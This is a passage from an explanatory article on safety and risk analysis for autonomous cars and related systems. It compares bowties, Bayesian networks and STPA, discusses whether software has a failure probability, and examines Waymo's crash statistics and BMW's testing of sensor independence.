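| Driving network fails | 50% | 5.6% | 10% |
| Emergency braking fails | 50% | 5.6% | 10% |
| Both fail | 25% | 0.31% | 2.8% |

Each barrier still fails 10% of the time overall, so a test of either one alone would find nothing different. But the two now fail together far more often:

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1/18 × 1/18 ≈ 0.028

The car has 2.8 collisions per 1,000 hours, nearly three times the bowtie's figure. When the driving network fails, it is raining 50% of the time, and emergency braking fails 28% of the time.

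A careful analyst could get the same answer from the bowtie by writing 0.28 in place of the second 0.1. But the bowtie wouldn't show the reason for that number, which matters when somebody wants to change the design. Suppose the company adds a third barrier that also fails 10% of the time overall. If rain affects it as it affects the other two, collisions fall from 2.8 to about 1.3 per 1,000 hours. If it works equally well in all weathers, they fall to 0.28. A bowtie with independent barriers would predict a tenfold improvement in both cases. Without any new equipment, the company could also reduce the rate to 0.31 per 1,000 hours by driving only in dry weather.

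Common causes of this kind can connect the two sides of a bowtie. In a chapter on offshore drilling, Khakzad Rostami identifies one that links a fault on the left side, which can let fluid into the well, with a barrier on the right side, the well's casing.

However, a Bayesian network includes a dependence only if someone knows about it and draws the arrow. In *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Dai and Kantarci (2025) converted a fault tree for collisions of autonomous vehicles into a Bayesian network. The tree has 29 basic events, including camera failure, misclassified objects, faulty brakes and bad weather. Weather is a separate cause of collisions, and the conversion rules add no arrow from it to the cameras or the lidar, although Dai and Kantarci write that it can make sensors less accurate. The five sensors meet at an AND gate, so they contribute to a collision only if the camera,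 lidar, radar, GPS and motion sensor all fail, which almost never happens without a common cause.

Dai and Kantarci set a budget of 100 failures per billion hours for the whole car, divided it at random among the events, and repeated this about ten times. The perception system contributed the most, 46 of the 100. But 8 of the 18 events that can cause a collision alone, or 44%, are perception failures, so the ranking mostly reflects how many events the tree has for each subsystem. To check the model, they confirmed that the Bayesian network gave the same collision probability as the fault tree, 0.001 over 10,000 hours. This shows that the conversion was correct, but it is not evidence about real cars. Dai and Kantarci present the figures as a first division of a safety target among components. The figures may serve that purpose, but a random division gives a designer little reason to prefer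 one target over another.

### From an accident back to its causes

If all a company knows is that a collision has happened, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that it was raining:

P(rain | collision) = 0.025 / 0.028 = 0.9

An investigator can use a Bayesian network to work out how likely it is that rain was present, given what is known about an encounter. It rains in 10% of encounters, but in 90% of collisions. After an alarming approach, the probability of rain is 50% if nothing is known about whether the brakes worked. If the driving network handled the obstruction well, the probability of rain is under 6%. In a bowtie, probabilities run only from left to right, from causes to consequences, so the analyst would have to do this reasoning separately.

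For the Bellwood tank, Khakzad Rostami entered a fire with moderate damage and few deaths as the outcome. The most probable combination of faults behind it was a failed pneumatic control unit, a failed infrared thermometer and a broken fan belt, with a probability of 0.244. The official investigators had also found a temperature-control malfunction and a broken belt. This agreement is encouraging but not a real test, because Khakzad Rostami built the model from their investigation. The investigators also found that the ventilation could not have handled so much vapour even with its belt intact. Inadequate ventilation has a probability of 1.5% in the model, which is much too low for a boiling tank, and no calculation on the network would reveal this error.

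Diagnosis also matters when different causes need different responses. Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Bayesian Networks and Fishbone Diagrams to Distinguish between Intentional Attacks*, consider a sensor at a Dutch floodgate that reports the wrong water level. If the sensor is broken, replacing it solves the problem, but if somebody is tampering with it, a new one will be just as vulnerable. Their Bayesian network combines evidence such as weak access control with the results of tests, such as whether the readings improve after cleaning. They collect the floodgate experts' knowledge with fishbone diagrams, which sort possible causes under a few headings, and then translate the diagrams into the network, because such experts find Bayesian networks hard to interpret. For a car, analysts can likewise use a bowtie to collect experts' knowledge and a Bayesian network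 to do the calculation.

### When the weather is uncertain

Rain can weaken both barriers in ReSonAte too, but its formula for an uncertain state loses the connection, because Hartsell and colleagues average the two halves of the bowtie separately:

R(collision) = R(top) × Σ P(s) × P(braking fails | s)

With the figures above, that is 10 × 0.1, or one collision per 1,000 hours, as if rain did not exist. To keep the connection, the rate of the top event has to go inside the sum, so that each state's rate meets the failure probability for the same state:

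R(collision) = Σ P(s) × R(top | s) × P(braking fails | s)

This gives 2.8. The error also arises during operation. If a sensor reading leaves a 50% chance that it is raining, the first formula gives 7.7 collisions per 1,000 hours and the second gives 12.7.

When the state is known, no averaging is needed, so the two formulas agree, giving 25 collisions per 1,000 hours in rain and 0.31 when it is dry. Hartsell and colleagues assumed that the car knew the environmental conditions, so their test results should not depend on the faulty average. However, the state has to include every condition that affects both barriers. A small child in dark clothes, for example, may be hard for both camera and radar to detect in any weather. If the state describes only weather and sensor faults, the barriers remain dependent within each state, and even the formula for a known state underestimates the collision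 rate.

### Adding a learned component to the network

A Bayesian network can also include a node for whether a learned component is working properly, with a runtime monitor supplying the evidence. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated platoon, a line of vehicles that closely follow a leader. A neural network identifies speed-limit signs, and a monitor called SafeML compares the colours of each image with those of training images for the sign the network identified. If they differ too much, SafeML flags the result as unreliable. The Bayesian network combines this flag with speed, distance and sensor quality to calculate how likely the system is to be in each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure".

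Without the monitor, a misread sign went unnoticed. As long as the vehicle was within the limit the software had read, the Bayesian network gave "fully safe" a probability of 42%, whether the reading was right or wrong. When the monitor raised a flag, "critical ML failure" became the most likely state, at 54%, even though speed and distance looked normal. The vehicle would then fall back to simpler cruise control.

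The test used only a handful of images. Two of the eight flagged readings were correct, which the researchers consider acceptable because the fallback is harmless. They also mention occasional misses. The ten cases they list with the monitor produce only four different sets of probabilities, one for each combination of flagged or not and speeding or not. The results therefore confirm that the tables respond to a flag as intended, but do not test whether 54% is the right number. With no flag and no speeding, the Bayesian network still put 28% on "elevated risk" or "high risk". If those were real frequencies, platooning would be alarming even under these conditions, so the probabilities are better read as a ranking of states.

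In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) apply the idea to a self-parking car to estimate how much confidence to place in its object detector under present conditions. They begin with a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and build a fault tree to find the conditions that contribute to it. They use those conditions to define the operating domain in measurable terms. Heavy rain, for instance, starts at 0.77 centimetres per hour. They then convert the fault tree into a Bayesian network and add nodes for how well the training data covered such conditions, how much the detector's outputs vary when parts of it are randomly switched off, and how thoroughly engineers tested the detector.

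While the car drives, the Bayesian network takes readings of weather, road type and speed as evidence and outputs a confidence score. SafeML's flag responds to a single odd image, whereas this score can fall because it has started to rain, before the detector has made any mistake. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran the system in the CARLA driving simulator as a proof of concept, with experts supplying the initial probability tables. The paper does not report whether the detector missed more pedestrians when the score was low, which a user of the score would most want to know.

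### Observing and intervening

Suppose the car's wipers come on whenever it rains, but don't affect the camera or radar. The chance of a collision in an encounter is then 25% with the wipers on and 0.3% with them off. A car without a rain sensor could sensibly use the state of its wipers to predict risk, but switching them off would not prevent any collisions, because rain would still fall on the camera and radar.

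The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(collision | wipers off) is the probability after seeing that the wipers are off, and P(collision | do(wipers off)) is the probability after somebody turns them off. To calculate the second, the analyst deletes all arrows into the wipers node, sets that node to "off" and leaves every other table unchanged. The wipers now carry no information about the weather, and the probability of a collision is 2.8%, the same as for an average encounter.

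With speed, the mistake could be dangerous. Suppose the car drives slowly in 80% of rainy encounters but only 10% of dry ones, and that its chances of a collision are as follows:

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20% | 45% |
| Dry | 0.2% | 0.32% |
| Average in the car's records | 9.5% | 1.4% |
| If it always drove at that speed | 2.2% | 4.8% |

Driving slowly is safer in both kinds of weather. Yet in the records slow driving looks about seven times as dangerous as fast driving, because the car is usually slow when it is raining. The last row corrects for this by taking the two weathers in their true proportions:

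P(collision | do(slow)) = 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.002 ≈ 0.022

Rain is a confounder here, a common cause of the action and the outcome. Correcting for it requires weather records and enough encounters at both speeds in each kind of weather. If the car had always slowed down for rain, no calculation on its records could show what happens when it doesn't.

To read the arrows as causes, an analyst needs knowledge beyond the probabilities. An arrow from rain to wipers and one from wipers to rain can fit the same data equally well, and only someone who knows how wipers work can choose between them. The diagram must also include the common causes of the action and the outcome, or at least enough measured variables to correct for them. Finally, the intervention must leave the other probability tables unchanged. For example, if pedestrians learn that these cars always drive slowly, some may step out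 more readily, and the old figures for encounters would no longer apply.

Part of the diagram can be checked against records, because it implies that certain variables are unrelated once others are known. In the wiper example, once it is known to be raining, the wipers should give no further information about the radar. If the records show that they do, an arrow or a common cause is missing. Hermann and Lampesberger recommend such checks before comparing interventions, and warn that correct mathematics cannot make up for wrong arrows. A wrong diagram can still pass the checks.

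The conversion rules do not guarantee that arrows are causal either. In the car's figures, emergency braking fails 28% of the time after an unsafe approach and 8% of the time otherwise. If the analyst has left rain out of the diagram, they must therefore draw an arrow from the top event to the braking system under Khakzad Rostami's rule. The resulting model correctly gives 2.8 collisions per 1,000 hours. But if its arrows are read as causal, it implies that a better driving network would make the radar more reliable, and so overstates the benefit of improving the network.

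In a less artificial case, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used simulated drives to refine the limits of a car's operating domain automatically. One resulting rule, for a low sun, places the car inside its domain when its headlights are below about 60 lux and outside when they are brighter. This rule may well describe the simulated runs, but it is poor evidence that dimming the headlights would make the car safer.

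Hermann and Lampesberger go furthest in using a converted bowtie to choose between actions, with a bank's instant-payments system as their example. Their software converts the bowtie, adds the safe state and marks the barriers that an operator can deliberately activate. In the worst of the three situations they describe, the probability of losing transactions is 0.27. An operator could reduce it to 0.18 by reversing the latest software change, to 0.12 by turning away some traffic, or to 0.09 by isolating the affected region, so an operator with time for only one action would isolate the region.

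The numbers are illustrative, and Hermann and Lampesberger say they offer a method and a prototype, with no statistical validation. In the example, the evidence for the worst situation also includes the failure of both isolation and the reversal. Setting either one to "works" must therefore mean trying it again later, but the model cannot represent a later attempt.

### Networks that change over time

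An analyst can update a bowtie over time without a Bayesian network, and *Dynamic risk analysis using bow-tie approach* (Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte, 2012) shows how. Khakzad Rostami's thesis describes the method for a sugar-dust explosion. Readings such as the air speed in the pipes change the probabilities on the left of the bowtie, while records of accidents and near misses change those of the barriers. ReSonAte's recalculation is broadly similar. In both methods, however, the analyst has to build in any connection between one moment and the next.

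A dynamic Bayesian network contains a copy of the variables for each time step, with arrows from one step to the next. For the car, rain in this minute becomes a parent of rain in the next. Suppose that rain continues into the next minute with a probability of 91%, and that a dry minute turns wet with a probability of 1%. In the long run, it still rains 10% of the time. The car has no rain sensor, and in the first minute it approaches an obstruction too fast. The probability of rain jumps from 10% to 50%. A minute later, before any new evidence, it is 46%:

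0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.46

The probability rises to 88% if the car approaches a second obstruction too fast, and falls to 31% if the car handles it well. A network without time steps would start again from 10% at each encounter and reach only 50% after the second bad approach. The dynamic version can therefore detect a lasting problem from a series of weak signals, before the first collision.

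Time steps also let a Bayesian network represent feedback, such as that between false alarms and the sensitivity of the brakes. Neither a bowtie nor an ordinary Bayesian network can show this. In a dynamic Bayesian network, this month's false alarms affect next month's settings, so the arrows only run forward in time. The payments example would work the same way, with the failed isolation in one step and the second attempt in the next.

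Sometimes only the order of failures matters. Khakzad Rostami models this order with discrete-time Bayesian networks, in which a component's states are the time intervals in which it might fail. Such a network can represent a spare that comes into use only after the main part has failed, or an accident that happens only if one part fails before another. Its tables are larger because each node has a state for every interval instead of just "works" and "fails", and the thesis includes a method for shrinking them.

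The thesis also updates the Bellwood model over four invented years of operation. By the end, the probability of the worst outcome, a fire with high damage and many deaths, had risen by four orders of magnitude, although no such fire had occurred. Khakzad Rostami presents this rise as an early warning, which near misses can provide. But the evidence for the first two years consists of four overflows without fire and one with fire, with no count of the uneventful days between them. A model that receives only accidents as evidence will overestimate how common they are. The safe state can represent the uneventful days, but only if someone enters them as evidence.

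Neither of the two 2025 systems for learned components reasons over time yet in the demonstrations described here, and Arshadizadeh and colleagues leave this to future work. In their platoon, one flagged sign and ten in a row lead to the same 54%, though ten in a row are much more likely to mean a dirty lens.

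## How are hazards found when no component has failed?

A Bayesian network, like a bowtie, gives a probability only to the accident paths that somebody has drawn. A path nobody thought of is left out of the total, and better data about the other paths will not reveal it. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" line sets aside some probability for such paths, but an engineer cannot learn from it what to fix.

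Analysts miss some paths to an accident because they look only for broken parts. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software was meant to shut down its descent engines at touchdown. The leg sensors used to detect touchdown also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software's requirements did not mention it. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Because no component failed, a fault tree of broken sensors and engines would not have included this accident.

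System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for anticipating accidents that can happen without a component failure. It uses the idea of feedback from control theory, in which a controller gives commands to a process, receives information about the result and adjusts its commands. STPA treats an accident as a case of inadequate control, whether or not a component has failed.

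### Going through the car's commands

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as a death or a damaged car, and then the states of the whole system that could lead to them in the worst surroundings. For the car, one such state is "the car does not keep a safe distance from obstructions". Leveson and Thomas call this a hazard, but in a bowtie the hazard is the obstruction itself, so "hazardous state" is a clearer name. Reversing this state gives the safety constraint that the car must keep a safe distance from obstructions. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components at this stage, because an analyst who starts from "brake failure" will easily overlook less obvious causes.

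The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what, and what information comes back. The driving network commands the brakes, steering and motor, and receives camera images. The emergency braking system also commands the brakes, using radar. Above both, the company's staff set the operating domain and the sensitivity of the emergency braking, and they receive reports of collisions and false alarms. The diagram shows that two controllers share the brakes. If the network starts to steer around an obstruction just as the emergency braking system stops the car, the car may end up halfway into the next lane, even though both controllers worked as designed.

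In the third step, the analyst takes each command and asks when it would be unsafe. There are four kinds of unsafe control action:

| How the command is unsafe | Example for the network's brake command |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | A pedestrian is in the lane and the network does not brake |
| The controller gives it | The network brakes hard for a shadow with a lorry close behind |
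| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The network brakes when the car no longer has room to stop |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The network releases the brakes when the pedestrian passes behind a parked van |

The second row leads to the rear-end collision that the car's bowtie left out. An analyst using STPA is more likely to find this collision, because they must ask when each command would be dangerous to give.

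The last step is to write scenarios that explain how each unsafe control action could arise. The network might release the brakes too soon because it responds only to what the camera shows now, and no requirement specifies how long it should allow for a pedestrian who has gone out of view. The engineer can then write that requirement. Other scenarios begin with a safe command that has no effect. When a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in 2012, the pilots commanded reverse thrust to slow it down. The touchdown had been so soft that the wheel switches did not register the aircraft's weight, so the system did not deploy reverse thrust. The pilots, expecting reverse thrust, raised the engine power and accelerated the aircraft towards an embankment.

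For the flooded road in San Antonio, the analyst examines the command "drive on". This command is unsafe when the water is too deep for the car, so the analyst asks whether the software has any measure of depth. A bowtie barrier for detecting the water and slowing down does not lead the analyst to that question. Examining the command still depends on someone thinking of water as a hazard.

STPA produces scenarios and requirements, but no probabilities. A control engineer can use equations for a feedback loop to calculate how far the car will travel before it stops, but the arrows in STPA's control structure have only labels. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the results by the losses they lead to, which orders them by severity. This helps little when nearly every scenario for the car ends in a collision.

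### What analysts find with STPA and with older methods

According to the handbook, analysts using STPA in every comparison found all the scenarios they found with older methods, and many more, at much lower cost. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) got a less one-sided result in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. They studied a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. They compared STPA with an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which an analyst asks how each part could fail and what would follow.

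Sulaman and colleagues found 21 hazards with FMEA and 22 with STPA. Eight of the FMEA hazards had no match in the STPA list, and the paper's table shows 11 STPA hazards with no match in the FMEA list. (The paper's diagram shows 9, because two broad STPA hazards each cover two from FMEA.) Three of those 11 were kinds of needless automatic braking, which an analyst can easily miss when looking for ways the brakes might fail to work. STPA also led to more detailed causes, such as delayed messages between parts. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the two methods deliver similar results. The study covered one system and a small number of hazards, and matching hazards across two lists takes judgement, but the eight that STPA missed are enough to contradict the handbook's claim.

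Other comparisons are more favourable to STPA. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* rates STPA above functional hazard analysis, another established method, for systems with a lot of software. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google that examined the reliability of a service and needed only two engineers working part-time for five months. They found defects in the service. By an estimate made in hindsight, knowing about these defects from the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

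Ordinary STPA may not examine enough of a learned component. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends it to decisions made during development and to the separate functions inside the component. For the car, one such decision could be to train the network without nighttime images. The extended version revealed hazards that ordinary STPA missed, as expected when more commands are examined, but it was more complex and took longer.

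*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) notes that safety engineers combine several tools to avoid missing hazards, including checklists and specialists who know about past incidents. In the braking study, an engineer who used both methods would have found 30 distinct hazards, instead of 21 or 22 with only one.

### Does software have a failure probability?

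To put STPA's scenarios into a risk model, an analyst needs a probability for each one, including those in which software gives the wrong command. Leveson objects to such numbers in the handbook's introduction. She argues that probabilities suit failures that happen at random, and that neither software nor people fail that way. A program that receives the same inputs in the same state does the same thing every time. The lander's software, for example, would have cut the engines whenever the legs produced that signal.

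Suppose an analyst had nevertheless given that software a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. Adding a second copy as a backup would not have reduced the risk, because both copies would have cut the engines at the same moment. But an analyst who treated the failures as occasional and independent would have calculated a risk of 1 in a million.

Leveson's criticism extends beyond software. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, writes that fault trees, bowties and standard probabilistic risk assessment rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. One of the handbook's cases concerns an airliner's lithium-ion batteries. The manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Another system should then have cleared the smoke, but the battery malfunction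 had shut down its power supply, so the two failures were not independent.

The usual reply accepts that software is predictable and places the chance outside it. *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, includes a statement of this argument. Nobody knows which inputs a program will receive next, or when it will receive one that makes it fail, so running the program is a random process with a failure rate. A trained network that no longer learns on the road is a fixed program in this sense. For such a program,

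rate of harmful behaviour = Σ P(x) × h(x)

The sum covers every situation x in the operating domain. P(x) is how often the situation occurs, and h(x) is 1 if this version of the software behaves harmfully in it and 0 if it does not. Suppose a car meets deep water on a fast road on one trip in 2 million, and the software always drives into it. This flaw causes harmful behaviour on one trip in 2 million, even though nothing about the software is random. If the company moves the same cars to a city where such floods are 50 times as common, the rate rises to one in 40,000 without any change to the code.

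The reply is right in principle, because a failure rate makes sense if it is defined for one version of the software in one operating domain. But Leveson's practical warning still holds, because h(x) is the same for both copies of a program, so adding a second copy doesn't change the sum. The rate also doesn't show which situations cause the harm.

Estimating the rate is harder than defining it. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* compares running a program to drawing balls from an urn, with black balls as failures. Counting the colours is useful only if every draw is made under the same conditions and someone records the colours correctly. An autonomous car can violate both conditions. A new kind of roadworks is a ball that was not in the urn during testing. An update changes the colours of some balls, and after retraining nobody knows which. If the car fails to recognise a closure sign,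 it may record the trip as uneventful.

Deliberate attack is the most serious problem, because an attacker chooses the inputs instead of drawing them at random. A pattern that makes the network misread a speed limit might appear by chance on one sign in a billion, but someone who knows the pattern can stick it on every sign in a street. The old estimate of P(x) is then useless for estimating the risk.

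Official standards also differ. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes one that rules out using software reliability rates in the same way as hardware failure rates, and notes that another, IEC 61508, recommends statistical testing of software. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the first standard's objection is to rates that analysts infer from how rigorously a team developed the software or how many defects it found. Such information is much weaker evidence than a count of harmful behaviour in a defined operating domain.

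### From an unsafe control action to a Bayesian network

STPA can help an analyst decide what to include in a Bayesian network, which can then rank the scenarios by importance. *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships* (Utne, Rokseth and colleagues, 2020) combines the two to design a risk model that an unmanned ship could run during a voyage. The ship's guidance system changes the planned route to avoid obstacles, while a person on shore supervises. The loss is a collision, and the hazardous state is the ship not keeping a safe distance from obstacles.

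An analysis of a ship's guidance system identified four unsafe control actions. The system might choose a route that passes too close to an obstacle, choose a safe route that the ship then does not follow, fail to change the route, or change it too late. The analysis includes seven scenarios for the first of these. In one, the software classifies an iceberg as a cargo ship and plans a route on the assumption that the object will move out of the way.

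The hazardous state becomes the last node in the Bayesian network, and the unsafe control action becomes its parent. Each scenario turns into a node for the function that goes wrong, and the causes of the scenario become that node's parents. For the iceberg, the result is:

visibility, obstacle type, classifier reliability → classification of obstacle → prediction of its behaviour → route too close to obstacle → safe distance lost

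The analyst has to supply some of these arrows. Utne and colleagues start by connecting every scenario directly to the unsafe control action, then ask whether any act through others. They decided that a wrong classification matters only because it leads to a wrong prediction, so they replaced its direct arrow with one to the prediction node. If the guidance system also leaves more room for some types of obstacle than for others, a wrong classification could cause an unsafe route even when the prediction is right, and the model would omit that path.

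Choosing the states also takes judgement. The weather node can be good, storm, rain, windy or fog, so someone must decide how to classify weather that is both rainy and windy. Adding states and arrows can make the tables very large. With the states the paper suggests, the table for classifying an obstacle has 54 combinations of parent states. The table for predicting the obstacle's behaviour would have 8,748 combinations if every listed cause kept its arrow.

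Converting the ship's control structure to a Bayesian network without time steps also loses its feedback. A change of course may cause another vessel to turn, which may require a further change, and the network cannot represent that loop. STPA still leaves the original problem of unforeseen paths, because Utne and colleagues listed what the guidance system needs to know by brainstorming. They left the probabilities for later work and did not validate the model, so their study shows how to build a network systematically, but not whether its estimates would be right.

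*STPA and Bowtie risk analysis study for centralized and hierarchical control architectures* uses STPA to find scenarios for groups of robots, then uses a bowtie to evaluate those scenarios.

Chaal, BahooToroody and colleagues at Aalto University did fill in the probabilities in *Towards system-theoretic risk assessment for future ships* (2022). They wanted to choose safety measures for a system that pumps seawater to cool a ship's machinery, with no crew on board to operate it. If the system fails, the ship loses power. One of the seven unsafe control actions they identified is that the controller does not open the valves to the standby cooler when the cooler in use is clogged. The cause could be a broken wire, a faulty pressure sensor, an error in the controller's algorithm or a failure of its hardware. The researchers joined the causes with OR gates and added a node for each possible safety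 measure.

When the measures in place were left unspecified, the model gave a probability of 0.33 that the flow of seawater would fall below the safe limit within a year. Alarms, software tests before and during operation, and a backup control module for the crew on shore together reduced this to 0.18. An alternative set of measures reduced it only to 0.31. Chaal and colleagues also recommend monitoring the health of sensors, but they rank such measures in the middle and bottom groups.

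The advantage of the first set depends heavily on the failure rates in the model. For each kind of software error, Chaal and colleagues used a rate of one per 100,000 hours, which over a year of 8,760 hours gives

1 − e^(−0.0876) ≈ 0.084

This rate comes from a 2006 publication by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, and was applied to a controller that existed only as a concept. Leveson would reject the number because software does not fail at random. The reply to her does not support the number either, since there was no fixed program whose behaviour could be measured in a defined operating domain. If the true rate were ten times lower, software testing would probably lose much of its lead over the other measures.

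## Where do the probabilities come from, and how far can they be trusted?

Chaal and colleagues had to borrow a failure rate because their controller did not exist yet. Once a system exists, engineers can test it and count its failures. But counting the worst accidents takes longer than most companies can wait, so analysts also test the parts separately, run simulations and ask experts. These methods require fewer miles than counting accidents but more assumptions.

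### Counting failures

Suppose a car passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a car has detected all of 1,000 pedestrians, the bound on its miss rate is 3 in 1,000. That is three times the estimate of 1 in 1,002 from the same record, because the estimate is an average and the bound allows for the possibility that the car was lucky. Every failure raises the bound:

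| Failures in n tests | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n |
| 1 | 4.7/n |
| 2 | 6.3/n |
| 3 | 7.8/n |

The same figures apply to crashes if n is the number of miles. American drivers have had 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car's fatal crash rate is no higher than the lower figure, a company would need about 270 million miles without a fatal crash. With one fatal crash, it would need about 430 million. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock used this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016) to conclude that test driving alone could not establish safety before release. At the time, no company had driven anywhere near that far without a human at the wheel.

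### What 271 million driverless miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That is nearly the same distance as in the calculation, but the record includes at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a Waymo stopped for a red light in San Francisco, another car stopped behind it, and an SUV hit them at high speed. One person died, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist rear-ended a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit them.

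With two fatal crashes, the upper bound is 2.3 per 100 million miles, which is above the human average. The record is compatible with a fatal crash rate well below the human one or somewhat above it, and Waymo itself writes that it has too few miles for a statistical result on deaths. Excluding the two crashes because the Waymo did not cause them would bring the bound back to 1.1, but a fair comparison would then also have to exclude crashes that other people caused from the human figure. Even involvement can be hard to define. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported that in August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

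It has enough for injuries:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The last row represents about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Even the upper bound for three crashes, 0.03 per million miles, is a seventh of the human rate. Waymo weighted the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

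*Rise of the machines*, a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the US, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles (Carrier Management, 2026), so allowing for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 75%. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives reductions of 76% for Phoenix and 35% for San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers.

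Some critics object that the comparison sets new cars full of sensors against an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They argue that the figures mainly show that automatic emergency braking works, as Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports. In insurance data covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent models, which suggests that the age of the cars explains little of the gap. A newer objection is that empty cars have nobody inside to hurt, and nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). But airbags open whether or not anyone is in the back seat, and the table shows the same 82% reduction for airbag deployments as for injuries.

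So the record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on the same city streets. It doesn't cover freeways, which Waymo excludes because it has too few miles on them, or snow, which is rare in its cities. The totals also combine every software release and count only crashes, so a car that enters a closed freeway without hitting anything just adds miles. Infobae reported that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that such totals can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents.

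### Three sensors and a thousand pedestrians

Waymo gathered most of this evidence after releasing its cars. A company that hasn't released a system needs the evidence first, but collecting it without a large fleet would take many years. Werling and colleagues call this the approval trap. In the safety framework for its first system that lets the driver look away, BMW avoided this problem by measuring the parts separately and calculating how their failures combine.

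In their main example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. A single sensor that misses a pedestrian cannot stop the car from braking, and a single false alarm cannot make it brake. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. By the rule (failures + 1)/(tests + 2), their miss probabilities are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. Braking fails if two or three sensors miss the same pedestrian, so if the misses are independent,

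p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

That is 1.1 in 100,000. To get the same estimate by testing the whole car, BMW would need about 100,000 encounters in a row without a failure. Measuring the sensors separately requires only about a hundredth as much data.

Almost all of that saving comes from the assumption of independence. If nobody assumes it, and the three sensors together never failed to trigger the brakes in the 1,000 encounters, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3 in 1,000, which is more than 250 times the calculated figure. Now suppose that some condition, such as spray from a lorry, blinds all three sensors once in 10,000 encounters. The failure probability becomes

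0.0001 + 0.000011 ≈ 0.00011

The system is ten times worse, yet the condition has a 90% chance of never arising in 1,000 encounters. Engineers who want to rely on the smaller number therefore have to look for such conditions deliberately.

### How BMW looks for shared causes

The engineers begin by listing anything that might affect a sensor, then test these factors on a track with dummy vehicles. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a vehicle protrudes into the lane, and the distance at which a sensor detects it might depend on how far it protrudes, its angle, the speed of the approaching car, and rain.

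One plan is to set all four factors low and raise them one at a time. With 20 runs for each of the five settings, this takes 100 runs and shows an effect of only protrusion and speed. A second plan tests all 16 combinations of low and high six times each. It takes 96 runs, gives more precise estimates, and also shows an effect of angle.

The reason is visible in the formula that Werling and colleagues used to generate the example's data:

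y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + noise

Here y is the detection distance, x₁ the protrusion, x₂ the angle and x₃ the speed. Each factor is −1 when low and +1 when high. Rain has no effect. At low speed, x₃ is −1 and the two terms containing the angle cancel. At high speed, a larger angle makes the sensor detect the vehicle much later. A team that varied the angle only at low speed would miss this effect, however many runs it made.

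Covering every combination of factors soon becomes impractical, since ten factors would have 1,024, so engineers use their knowledge of the sensors to decide which combinations to skip. A factor that barely affects any one sensor can still matter if it affects all three, so Werling and colleagues keep such factors in the model. For example, radar and lidar can both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background. Ice can also defeat a backup. If it makes the steering fail and the backup is to brake to a halt, the vehicle will have to brake on ice too.

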